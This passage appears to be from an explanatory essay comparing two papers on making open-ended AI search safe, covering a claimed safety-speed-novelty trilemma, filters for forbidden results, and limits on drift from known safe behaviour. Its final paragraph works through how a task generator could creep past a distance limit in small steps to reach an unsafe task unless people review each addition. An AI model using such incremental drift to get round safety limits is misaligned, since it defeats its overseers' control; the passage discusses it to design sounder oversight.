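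Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent whose public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This example shows that growth can outpace security, but not that it must. In the humanoid experiment, a more precise filter allowed a higher return with the same safety. That experiment did not measure novelty, but it suggests that a better filter can ease the trade-off.

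### What would each side accept as a filter?

The two positions overlap and differ mainly in the kind of boundary they propose. Ecoffet and colleagues want open-ended search to be safe. Sheth and colleagues say that they do not want to restrict its development broadly, and they would accept weaker guarantees in art and games than in science or robotics. Both papers also support human guidance of the search.

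Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a test called *selective discovery*. The search is given lists of wanted and forbidden kinds of result, and must find good examples of the wanted kinds without ever producing a good example of a forbidden one. In a simpler version, it must find as many different robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. An acceptable filter would therefore block only known dangers. This would preserve most of the search's creativity, but an unfamiliar attack might be on neither list.

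Sheth and colleagues propose keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This would block unfamiliar attacks, provided that the distance reflects danger and not just wording, but it would also block useful, harmless tasks that are unfamiliar. They also suggest limits on how much each output can differ from the last, rules that the system must never break, and overseers that adapt as the system changes. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), ELLIS Institute Tübingen's summary of the paper, acknowledges that very tight constraints could remove the creativity that makes such systems valuable.

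A limit on distance from known safe tasks works only if the set of those tasks is trustworthy. Suppose the limit is 0.1 on a hazard scale, the most hazardous known safe task is at 0.2, and tasks above 0.6 are unsafe. If every accepted task then counts as safe, the generator can advance by 0.1 at each step and propose an unsafe task, at 0.7, on the fifth. If a task joins the set only after people have checked it, the generator can go no further than 0.1 beyond what they have approved, and the search can expand only as fast as they review tasks.
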